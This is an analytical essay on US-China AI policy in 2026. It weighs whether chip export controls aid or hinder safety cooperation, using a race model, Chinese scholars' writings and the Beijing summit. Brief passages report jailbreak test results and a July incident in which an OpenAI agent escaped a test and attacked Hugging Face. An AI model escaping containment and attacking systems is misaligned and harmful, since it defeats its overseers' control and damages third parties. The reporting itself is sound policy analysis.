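Supporters of the controls can reasonably answer that advisers on chip policy can't decide whether Washington will seek an agreement. If it won't, easing the controls gives up part of the American lead and gets nothing in return. Alesziegler grants that a secure lead could in theory help, since a government that no longer feared being overtaken might regulate its own companies and invite other countries to join. But this would be a dangerous plan to try first, because it relies on Washington using its advantage for safety.

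A later post adds that China is unlikely to accept a permanently lower ceiling on its AI, because it remembers the century in which technologically superior powers exploited it. Any agreement would therefore have to set the same limit for both countries. The further controls push China behind, the more the United States would have to give up to reach equal terms, so effective controls could make Washington less willing to sign. The post raises the possibility that this is why Cold War nuclear arms treaties came only after the Soviet Union had more or less caught up.

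Cold War history is mixed on whether rivals need parity to reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed by treaty to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union was close to parity. But they had agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, when the United States still had far more weapons. Inequality seems to have been a bigger obstacle to limiting arsenals than to limiting a shared danger. Similarly, a gap in chips might hinder a joint pause but still allow incident reporting or crisis contacts.

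### Leads and enmity in a race model

Both camps rely on ideas about how rivals behave in a race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) put such ideas into a short mathematical model that researchers still cite. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

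A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses its best safety level given what the others choose.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leading team is ahead of the second by a margin Δ. To catch up, the second team has to cut its safety to *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level, and that is also the value it can expect from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

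*s* = Δ / *e*

and this is the highest level of safety the leader can afford without tempting the second team to overtake it (the level cannot go above 1). With a margin of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is only 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent.

Closer rivals therefore make the race more dangerous, which supports the case for a longer American lead. But enmity matters just as much, and chip controls may increase both the lead and enmity. In this model, controls reduce the danger only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. If controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, safety falls slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375. If enmity rises only to 0.6, safety improves to 0.5.

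Adding teams to the race usually raises the risk too. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*) if *µ* is less than *en*. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, that is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

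These results give some support to Qian's critic, who wants fewer countries to control powerful AI. They also support the Chinese scholars' concern with trust, since Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology or merging projects.

However, the model fits the real race imperfectly. The relevant margin is between the first team and the second, whatever their nationality. If the leading American company's closest rival is also American, holding China back gives the leader no more time. The model also assumes that the leader spends its whole margin on safety, which no chip rule requires.

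In the model, the race is never safer than when nobody knows how capable any team is, because teams that know they are close to each other have more reason to take risks. Shared evaluation could therefore do harm if it revealed that two rivals were nearly level, which is another argument for exchanging test methods before results. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it hinders public debate about the dangers.

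Later models give more weight to the fear of losing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), rivals keep racing no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be, and developers who think coming second would be infinitely bad dismantle their safeguards to go faster. Tse feared that the controls could already look to China like part of a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. These models suggest that if Chinese leaders came to believe that, they would cut back on safety even if they fully understood the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that removing the contest as a first step closes most of the gap between racing and coordinated development, although its numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

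### A break-even example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what the two sides would have to establish. Suppose that cooperation between the United States and China would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and that the two countries would have a 30 percent chance of achieving it without chip controls.

If the controls lower that chance to 20 percent, they add a tenth of 10 points, or 1 point, of risk, and are worth having only if the longer American lead cuts risk by more than that. If instead they work as leverage and raise the chance to 35 percent, they cut risk by half a point and are worth having even if the lead does nothing for safety. The last column below assumes that the lead itself cuts risk by half a point.

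| Chance of cooperation with controls | Effect on risk through cooperation | Total effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1 point higher | 0.5 points higher |
| 30 percent | None | 0.5 points lower |
| 35 percent | 0.5 points lower | 1 point lower |

The lead has the same benefit in every row, but the controls do harm in the first row and good in the others. Two people who agree about the value of a lead can therefore still disagree about the controls, because one thinks they make cooperation less likely and the other thinks they make it more likely. This is the main disagreement on the forum. It would matter less if the lead were worth a great deal, since a lead that cut risk by 3 points would justify the controls in every row. But a lead could also add to the risk if American developers used it only to go faster.

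The size of the cooperation effect also depends on the kind of cooperation at stake. If an agreement would cut risk by only 2 points, the same fall in the chance of an agreement, from 30 to 20 percent, raises risk by only a fifth of a point. Someone who expects little from US-China agreements can therefore accept everything Qian and the Chinese scholars say about lost trust and still support the controls.

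Nobody has measured how the controls change the chance of cooperation, and the effect may differ from one administration to the next. Resentment of the controls can harm cooperation whatever Washington intends. Using them as leverage can help only if an American government is willing to trade some of them for safety commitments, and if Beijing wants the chips enough to make those commitments.

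## The May 2026 summit and the dispute over conditions for talks

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president since 2017. He and Xi Jinping agreed to restart official talks on AI after a two-year gap. Around the time of the visit, Chinese scholars wrote about what the talks should cover. Americans argued over whether Washington should tighten its chip controls before talking, trade them away, or leave them out of the talks.

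### What the leaders agreed

On 7 May, before the summit, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a Wall Street Journal story that the US and Chinese governments were considering AI talks. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that the ministry said it had "no information available at this time".

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. MacCarthy and Schonander see this as the turning point in the effort to restart official talks. Anthropic said the model had found previously unknown vulnerabilities, declined to release it publicly, and shared it with selected organisations so they could strengthen their defences. No Chinese institution was among them, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right, the governments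 resumed talks because of an alarming new capability rather than a change in the chip rules.

The two governments described their agreement differently. Domino Theory reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Beijing confirmed the talks only on 19 May, when Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*). He talked about social progress and common welfare, but did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but Concordia AI noted that the Chinese side had not confirmed this timing.

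Bessent's goal of keeping AI models from criminals and terrorists would be awkward for China. Anyone can download most of its leading models, so meeting that goal would mean no longer publishing them. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to do that as an indirect attempt to hold back its AI industry. The talks could therefore revive Chinese suspicions of US containment even if nobody mentioned chips.

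It is unclear how much the leaders discussed chips. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) collects the American statements. On 14 May Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion". The next day Trump first said the subject "didn't come up", then said it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said afterwards that it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

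The summit is also a small test of the claim that new restrictions just before a meeting harm it. In the preceding weeks, the White House had issued a memorandum accusing mainly Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The State Department had told its diplomats to raise the same complaint abroad, and a House committee had advanced a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Xi agreed to the talks anyway, but none of these steps imposed new controls, and Washington was approving sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies at the same time.

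### What Chinese experts wrote

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS published three articles in less than a month. Her April article, *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, responded to the American complaints about distillation. She pointed out that distillation is a common technique of uncertain legal status, and that American companies have used similar methods on one another. She thought Washington now considered slowing its competitors as important as staying ahead of them, and worried about "security narratives" turning into "tools of exclusion". Most of the harm she described was economic, such as fewer choices for developing countries and slower innovation. Her only comment on safety was that treating too much technology as a security matter "complicates international cooperation" while making dialogue more urgent.

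Xiao's article of 12 May, *Beyond the AI Race*, does not mention chips or export controls. She argues that the idea of a race makes speed the priority and leads each government to interpret even the other's precautions as hostile. She calls lack of trust the main obstacle to cooperation and proposes to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". If the two countries could do that, Washington could keep its export controls and still work with China on safety.

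She suggested exchanges on how to evaluate models, exercises that rehearse system failures, and agreed ways to communicate about incidents before anyone knows who or what caused them. In May she hoped this work would gradually rebuild a minimum of trust, but by September she no longer gave that as its purpose.

Only the article of 14 May, which warns about a zero-sum outlook, links export controls to safety cooperation, and the link is loose. Xiao asks Washington for "a shift in mindset" away from treating every part of AI governance as containment, but does not ask it to change any rule. A Chinese version opens the June collection by Xiao and colleagues, so she was also writing for Chinese readers. Later in May she hosted a podcast on whether the new dialogue could restore trust. The programme notes, Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), list "complex controls" among the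 difficulties facing Track 2, and one segment discussed whether such meetings are merely empty talk.

Sun Chenghao argued in November 2024 that American suppression was making China less willing to cooperate. In May 2026 he did not repeat this argument or ask for chips. *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities* mentions "technology controls" once, in a list of subjects that Sun thinks get too much attention compared with global governance. Sun (2026) writes of "persistent deficits in strategic trust" in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, but he is discussing arms control.

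Sun mainly wanted to build on the 2024 understanding about human control of nuclear weapons. He suggested that Britain, France and Russia could adopt it too, and that experts could go through nuclear decision-making step by step to find where AI would be dangerous. He considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He also thought that Trump's wish to be known as a peace president gave Beijing an opportunity. Sun may not have changed his mind about the controls, since he had good reason to leave out an old grievance just before a summit that his government wanted to go well.

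Cai Cuihong's article comes closer to the scholars' argument, although she does not name export controls either. Cai expects Washington to keep control of "key technology chains" and says that serious cooperation has to begin by acknowledging competition. In her view, the harder each country tries to gain security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become without shared guardrails. She also warns that if governments treat too much of AI as a security matter, "the space for cooperation will shrink". This is the moderate claim that American policy makes cooperation harder, applied to security policy in general.

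Cai's conditions concern how the talks work. She holds that neither country should write the standards and have the other submit to inspection, and that other countries should take part in global rules. According to the Fudan centre's review of the summit, Bessent wanted to put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". This would violate her principle of reciprocity even if Washington lifted every restriction on chips.

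On 13 May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank, published *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), a long essay that describes US-China relations as having reached a "strategic stalemate" and looks for a way to coexist. According to Concordia AI's summary of what the essay says about AI, the CICIR researchers cite Mythos and the International AI Safety Report, warn that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological or financial trouble, and argue that only China and the United States can lead the world towards effective governance. The summary contains no complaint about chips, although CICIR has good reason to repeat the government's grievances.

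Concordia AI collected these views in a survey for foreign readers, noting that they are not official policy but help shape the debate in China. It concluded that China's policy community "appears open to dialogue on risks from advanced AI". None of its summaries of Xiao, Sun, Cai and CICIR mentions export controls. That is fair to most of the texts, but the survey uses Xiao's article of 12 May rather than the one of 14 May, which names the controls. Someone who read only the survey could easily conclude that Chinese experts hardly mind the controls. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, had said seven months earlier that the controls were perhaps one of the most significant obstacles to cooperation.

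Three research assistants at the Fudan centre, where Cai is deputy director, drew the most direct link between chips and the AI talks. On 25 May they called chips a "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the talks. They rejected Trump's explanation that Chinese companies had chosen not to buy the H200, and blamed Washington's conditions, including the payment to the US government and the testing on American soil. They thought China was willing to discuss AI safety but unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip sales in place of fair market access.

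If officials in Beijing think this way, the controls will affect how much they trust American safety proposals. But the three authors did not say that talks must wait until the controls are eased. They expected gradual, technical discussions of individual export issues and thought the two countries could cooperate in specific areas in the meantime.

Nobody in this group claimed that the controls make cooperation impossible, or asked Washington to avoid new restrictions before a meeting.

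| Text | What it contains on controls | Claim about cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao, April | Export controls, in passing | Excessive security policy makes it harder |
| Xiao, 12 May | Nothing | Race thinking makes it harder |
| Xiao, 14 May | Export controls, as a sign of rivalry | Zero-sum thinking makes it harder |
| Sun, 12 May | "Technology controls", in passing | None about controls |
| Sun, 13 May | Nothing | None about controls |
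| Cai, 14 May | Nothing by name | Excessive security policy makes it harder |
| CICIR, 13 May | Nothing in Concordia AI's summary | None in the summary |
| Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 25 May | Chip controls, at length | Chips are a test of sincerity |

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a paper asking Washington to tighten the controls. It describes two possible futures. In the one Anthropic prefers, the United States and its allies restrict China's access to computing power, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington does not act and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic estimated the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more and admitted such estimates are uncertain.

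Anthropic mainly fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI for repression and military advantage. But it also argues that if American and Chinese companies are nearly level, they will feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. This matches the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which developers take fewer safety precautions when the race is close.

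The company says it supports dialogue with Chinese experts on AI safety "when possible". It thinks the prospects are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", because a lead gives Americans more influence over safety in China. In its preferred future, the lead also gives Washington "significant leverage" to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance.

Anthropic gives no example of a larger lead producing better cooperation. By Anthropic's own estimate, the US lead might have been only several months at the time of the summit agreement, so the two governments did not need a gap of a year or two to agree to talk. The United States was also ahead throughout 2025, when no official talks took place. Beijing might still need to be further behind before it accepts demanding terms, such as limits on its own models. That would be consistent with Anthropic's view, but the summit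 cannot confirm it.

Anthropic wants to lengthen the lead by closing gaps in the existing controls. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The controls did not prevent this because they covered the sale of chips, not their remote use. Anthropic also wants action against distillation, which it calls industrial espionage. It argues that tighter chip controls would help with this too, because distilling a model effectively takes a lot of computing power.

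Anthropic cites several figures to argue that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It writes that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Tse had made a similar point in October 2025 about Chinese companies in general. But some laboratories may test without publishing the results.

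Anthropic also repeats the Foreign Affairs essay's jailbreaking figures, 94 percent for DeepSeek's R1-0528 and 8 percent for American models, and attributes them to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It adds that in an independent assessment in April 2026, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed to refuse requests about weapons of mass destruction far more often than leading American models did.

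The gap in the CAISI test is too large to dismiss, although it concerns one model and one technique. It offers less support for chip controls, because having fewer chips does not make a developer's model refuse more often. At best, the model is less capable and does less damage when it complies. The figures also support sharing red-teaming methods, as Cai proposes, because the developers who most need better safeguards are the ones Anthropic wants to restrict.

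### The replies to Anthropic

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, wrote the most detailed reply. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he challenges seven of Anthropic's assumptions and compares its certainty to religious faith. He objects mainly to the company's timetable. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei expected AI to surpass almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and in the new paper Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. Ding's research suggests that earlier general-purpose technologies took much longer to affect national power. Electricity, for example, changed armies over decades, mostly through communications and transport.

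This matters for the controls because they slow China now but also encourage it to build its own chip industry and supply chains that Washington cannot restrict later. Ding thinks that if AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, a short lead is worth less and these long-term drawbacks matter more. A reader objected below the article that Ding hardly considers the possibility that AI will improve itself very quickly. Ding does address it, but mostly by citing an OpenAI project, which is thin evidence for a forecast about whole economies and armies. In that project, three engineers built software entirely with AI and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up bad code.

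Ding discusses safety cooperation only in a note, but there he directly addresses the Chinese scholars' concern. If Anthropic really wants to work with China on safety, he writes, "it's hard to ignore that intensified chip controls will undermine cooperation". He thinks this would matter especially if governments used chips to verify agreements on AI. The controls might be worth the harm to cooperation, but their supporters should acknowledge that harm.

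His statement is firmer than anything Xiao, Sun or Cai wrote in May. He gives no evidence for it either, but Beijing's suspicion of Nvidia's chips makes his example of verification plausible.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and quotes Armstrong and colleagues in support. But the sentence he quotes is about how adding teams to a race can reduce the danger in some conditions, not about the size of the lead. In the same model, a longer lead reduces the danger provided that hostility doesn't grow as fast, so the quotation doesn't count against Anthropic. His point about lost cooperation is a better objection, because hostility also increases the danger in the model.

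Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, makes a similar objection. Domino Theory quotes him as writing that Anthropic does not explain why deeper engagement on safety could survive "sharper competitive denial". He also argues that a strategy that publicly describes Chinese progress as a product of theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition will make technical dialogue "harder, not easier".

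Anthropic could fix some of this by changing its tone. Zilan Qian wanted the same from American researchers who called export controls "AI safety". Anthropic wrote that it respects the Chinese people and that its quarrel is with the Party, but this distinction is unlikely to help much because Chinese laboratories and institutes would need the Party's approval to cooperate.

China's state press gave a weaker answer. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) accuses the company of trying to weaken its competitors. It notes that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts on salaries of up to $295,000, and cites a price comparison in which Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in keeping Chinese rivals behind. That interest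 is relevant, but it does not show that the policy is wrong.

The newspaper also complains that Anthropic called for tougher measures "rather than advocating dialogue", but omits Anthropic's explicit support for dialogue on safety. It does not argue that tighter controls would make a catastrophe more likely. *AI for good* (2026), published on 25 June by People's Daily Online, the website of the Party's newspaper, went a little further. It accused American companies and politicians of "deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation" after the two leaders had agreed to talk, and blamed false stories about China's AI industry.

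### Tighten, trade or separate

Bessent told CNBC, according to Domino Theory, that he thought China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. He doubted that the new talks would be the same if China had such a large lead instead. His explanation is at least plausible. China had neither access to Mythos nor a model equal to it, so it had reason to want to know what the Americans were planning.

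But Bessent was explaining why Beijing would enter talks, whereas the scholars are concerned with how much it would agree to in them. Both could be right, because fear of falling behind may bring officials to a meeting while resentment makes them less willing to share anything. Bessent also did not say how much of the lead he attributed to export controls, so his remark does not support tightening them.

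Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, does make that argument. He thinks China sees the American wish to talk as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. He therefore argues that Washington should combine narrow talks on safety with tighter controls, to "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible". With a secure lead, Washington could adopt the AI rules it thinks best and then press China to adopt them too. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that even stricter controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

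McGuire's suspicion has some support, since people who attended the Geneva talks recalled the Chinese side turning quickly to export controls. The history of the controls also supports his claim that they do not rule out cooperation. But Xiao, Sun and Cai worry that American policy makes cooperation harder, not that it makes it impossible. To answer them, McGuire would need to show that little cooperation is lost or that a longer American lead is worth the loss.

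His plan also conflicts with the condition Cai cares about most. He hopes for agreements that place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Cai says China will not accept a framework it had no part in making, and it would be accepting one if Washington wrote the rules first and used its lead to press them on Beijing. She could be wrong about what Beijing would accept under enough pressure, but a government that signs under pressure has less reason to report its accidents honestly, and incident reporting is one of the most useful things the talks could produce.

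Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist also at the Council on Foreign Relations, takes the opposite view. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and thinks Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact. He argues that they did not stop China from building powerful AI, so Americans should not see them as "something we could never compromise on". Anthropic attributes China's progress to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation, and concludes that Washington should enforce the controls better. If Anthropic is right, loosening the controls would be a bigger concession than Mallaby thinks, but it would also get Washington more from Beijing in return.

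Of the American proposals, Mallaby's takes the Chinese grievance most seriously, but the Chinese articles from May do not ask for the trade he proposes. Xiao wanted to keep AI risk separate from rivalry, and Sun wanted to expand an existing understanding on nuclear weapons. Mallaby's plan also depends on Beijing wanting the chips. Beijing was holding back from buying the H200, so Washington might have to offer Nvidia's more advanced B30A, whose sale it had not approved. McGuire could fairly reply that this is the kind of concession he expects China to seek.

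A week before the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that talks should build a common understanding, not negotiate specific outcomes. In July they added that export controls should stay off the agenda and that Washington should not consider exchanging better chips for Chinese limits on open models. They thought supporters of tighter controls could accept talks on these terms, and McGuire also wants the controls left out.

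Under their plan, government experts from both countries would meet regularly to compare how they test for specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. The two authors take the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would act for its own reasons, and neither would make its precautions depend on the other's. Red lines might follow once the experts had built some trust. The authors also say Washington should not use the talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models.

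This is the closest American match to what Xiao and Cai proposed. It separates risk from rivalry, as Xiao did, and is consistent with Cai's refusal to let safety become another means of control. It requires less of either government than McGuire's or Mallaby's plan, so it is easier to start, but it may produce little beyond better information. Comparing test methods would not stop a company in either country from releasing a dangerous model.

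Export controls lower trust even when officials leave them off the agenda. American officials tried to keep them out of the talks in Geneva, but the Chinese delegation raised them. The Fudan researchers expected Beijing to judge American sincerity by US chip policy, wherever officials discussed it.

There may be no official place to discuss export controls other than the AI dialogue. The summit also produced a Board of Trade for bargaining over goods, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* suggests that the board will deal with "non-sensitive goods" such as farm products and energy, and leave advanced semiconductors and export controls "outside the room". If the AI talks exclude them too, Chinese officials will have more reason to raise them there anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander allow for separate talks on export controls "if the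 parties want to pursue" them. Their plan would probably work better if Washington offered such talks, even if it didn't intend to concede much.

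## Restrictions and renewed dialogue, June to December 2026

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, four weeks after Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks, the US government applied export controls to AI models for the first time. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the department cited a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

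The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, much as the deemed export rule does for technical data. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the department sent it as an unpublished letter, so outsiders know its reasons mostly secondhand. Anthropic called the affair a narrow misunderstanding. One report, based on a single source, claimed that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it, but Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter. The order may have had little to do with China, though it shut out Chinese researchers among others.

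Taken literally, it shut out British and Japanese safety testers too. This obstructs joint testing more directly than any chip rule. Shanghai AI Lab tested closed American models in 2025, but foreign laboratories cannot test a model that foreigners may not use. The department had reversed its decision on Fable 5 by 1 July, when Graylin and Rosenwasser published their article, so the damage was at least brief.

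Hoefer also asks how Washington should decide which models to control. It could restrict only models that let an adversary do something new, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if similar models are already available. The second approach is easier to administer but could cover nearly every frontier model. The first requires officials to know what other countries' models can do, and comparing test results with Chinese laboratories would be one way to find out.

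The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own machines. Z.ai had almost certainly begun building the model before the order, but it evidently saw the order as a selling point.

### Kimi K3 and Xi's speech in Shanghai

The next dispute concerned Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July and described as the largest open model in the world. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. American politicians and companies had already accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, and K3's release intensified the argument. Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards.

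The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that administration officials considered action against Chinese open models but had taken none by September, after American technology companies objected. The officials had also exempted those models from the confidential framework for checking American models before release.

Meanwhile, China's Commerce Ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting exports of AI models. Discussing the reports on the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China guessed that companies might be able to offer a new model online at once but have to pass a security review before publishing its weights. This would partly serve Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from criminals, though Beijing would have its own reasons for doing it. It would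 also make joint testing harder in one respect, since American researchers would have to wait for the weights.

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July with a speech calling for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. According to Ng and Chan, he also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI, a longstanding Chinese complaint about American restrictions.

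That month the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the danger of superintelligence, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo collecting Chinese statements on the subject. The memo does not discuss chip controls, and it quotes Xi on preventing loss of control but leaves out his complaint about national security, which Western readers could therefore easily miss. It also quotes Zeng Yi and Xue Lan from an April panel with Senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng said that nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough, and Xue said that existing agreements on AI were fragmented. The memo is good evidence that senior Chinese figures talk about the danger in public, but much weaker evidence of what Beijing would sign, because most of the official statements favour broad global frameworks that would require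 little of China.

Just before the conference, 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement with China to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, saw it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain and India. Cai Cuihong had said China must have a place to help write rules, and the new body provides one, but it does not replace a direct emergency link between Washington and Beijing.

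### Xiao Qian's article of 3 September

Xiao Qian published *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* more than three months after the May agreement, when the two sides had still not met for the new dialogue. Her article connects restrictions to the talks more directly than anything she wrote in the spring.

Xiao starts with signs of agreement. The heads of DeepSeek and Google DeepMind had begun discussing artificial general intelligence in public, Trump had issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security in June, and Xi had given his speech in July. The chair of the Shanghai conference had also called for cooperation against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, much the same aim Bessent had announced in May.

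Experts already discuss many of these problems at IDAIS and in Track 2 meetings, so she concludes that the main obstacles are political rather than technical. That is true of getting permission to start joint work, but keeping test questions secret and handling dangerous biological results would be difficult even between friendly governments.

She thinks both governments contradict themselves. Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese frontier AI as a strategic threat and expanding sanctions and export controls. Beijing asks for technical talks free of politics but has published no clear agenda, so the Americans have been able to supply many of the topics. China could publish an agenda without any American concession.

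Xiao suggests improving the political conditions by avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. She also wants less rhetoric that treats every advance in AI as a move in a rivalry, and more room for technical experts to keep working together. She gives no example of a restriction spoiling a meeting, and says only that progress is "likely to depend on a minimum level of mutual confidence".

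For the agenda, she takes three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report:

| Category | Examples | What Xiao proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Cyberattacks, biological misuse, fraud | Protected types of infrastructure, voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities, compatible watermarks |
| Malfunctions of frontier systems | Models that fail or behave unexpectedly | A regular technical working group on test methods, testing before release and incident reports |
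| Systemic risks | Harm to children, lost jobs, disrupted education | Cooperation on child protection, retraining and education |

The second category is the closest to shared evaluation. The third is the least sensitive, as she says, but would also do the least to reduce catastrophic risk. The first may be harder than she suggests, because criminals will not respect a list of protected power stations. Such a list would matter mainly as a promise by the two governments to restrain their own hackers.

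Xiao also describes an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist groups know the most about frontier risks, but only governments can make policy or manage a crisis. She would therefore begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, who could alert each other to serious incidents, unexpected model behaviour and newly discovered vulnerabilities. If this worked, it could grow into a fuller crisis mechanism.

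Experts would need venues, online or in third countries, where they could compare methods and disagree openly without political or regulatory consequences for themselves or their employers. Meeting in a third country would solve some travel problems, but US export rules on biological information would still apply.

Xiao illustrates why contact matters with an incident in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. She writes that an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped to contain the agent, and takes this as a sign that international cooperation is important. On the Trivium China Podcast, Schaefer explains that Hugging Face first tried commercial American models, but their safeguards could not tell an attacker from a company defending itself. It then turned to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released the day after the June order.

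This is a good argument for open models, but the two governments did not cooperate. A company used a model that anyone could download. Xiao's emergency contacts would have mattered more if the agent had broken into a Chinese company and officials in Beijing had needed to know quickly whether someone in America had sent it.

### American proposals for the September talks

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, published its proposals shortly before the first round. It wanted officials to discuss loss of control of AI and ways to "pace the frontier", or moderate the speed of AI development. It argued that this requires self-interest on both sides, but not mutual trust. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The Center thinks Beijing probably worries most about an American laboratory releasing a model too quickly.

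If that is right, a fall in trust need not stop the two countries from discussing the worst dangers, and might even make Beijing more eager to learn what American companies are doing. But the think tank is guessing at the Party's reasoning. Self-interest also gives a government more reason to attend meetings than to share sensitive test results.

Chinese state television had published two principles for the talks. Genuine security threats should be separated from technological competition, and Washington should prove that any rules also bind American companies. The American think tank accepted the first as a basis for discussion and thought that the United States had mostly met the second, because state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and Illinois had passed a law requiring independent audits. This judgment is generous, since the audits begin only in January 2028 and the federal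 framework was secret. Neither principle includes a demand for chips. The report also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, so some on the Chinese side were still proposing shared evaluation nearly four years into the controls.

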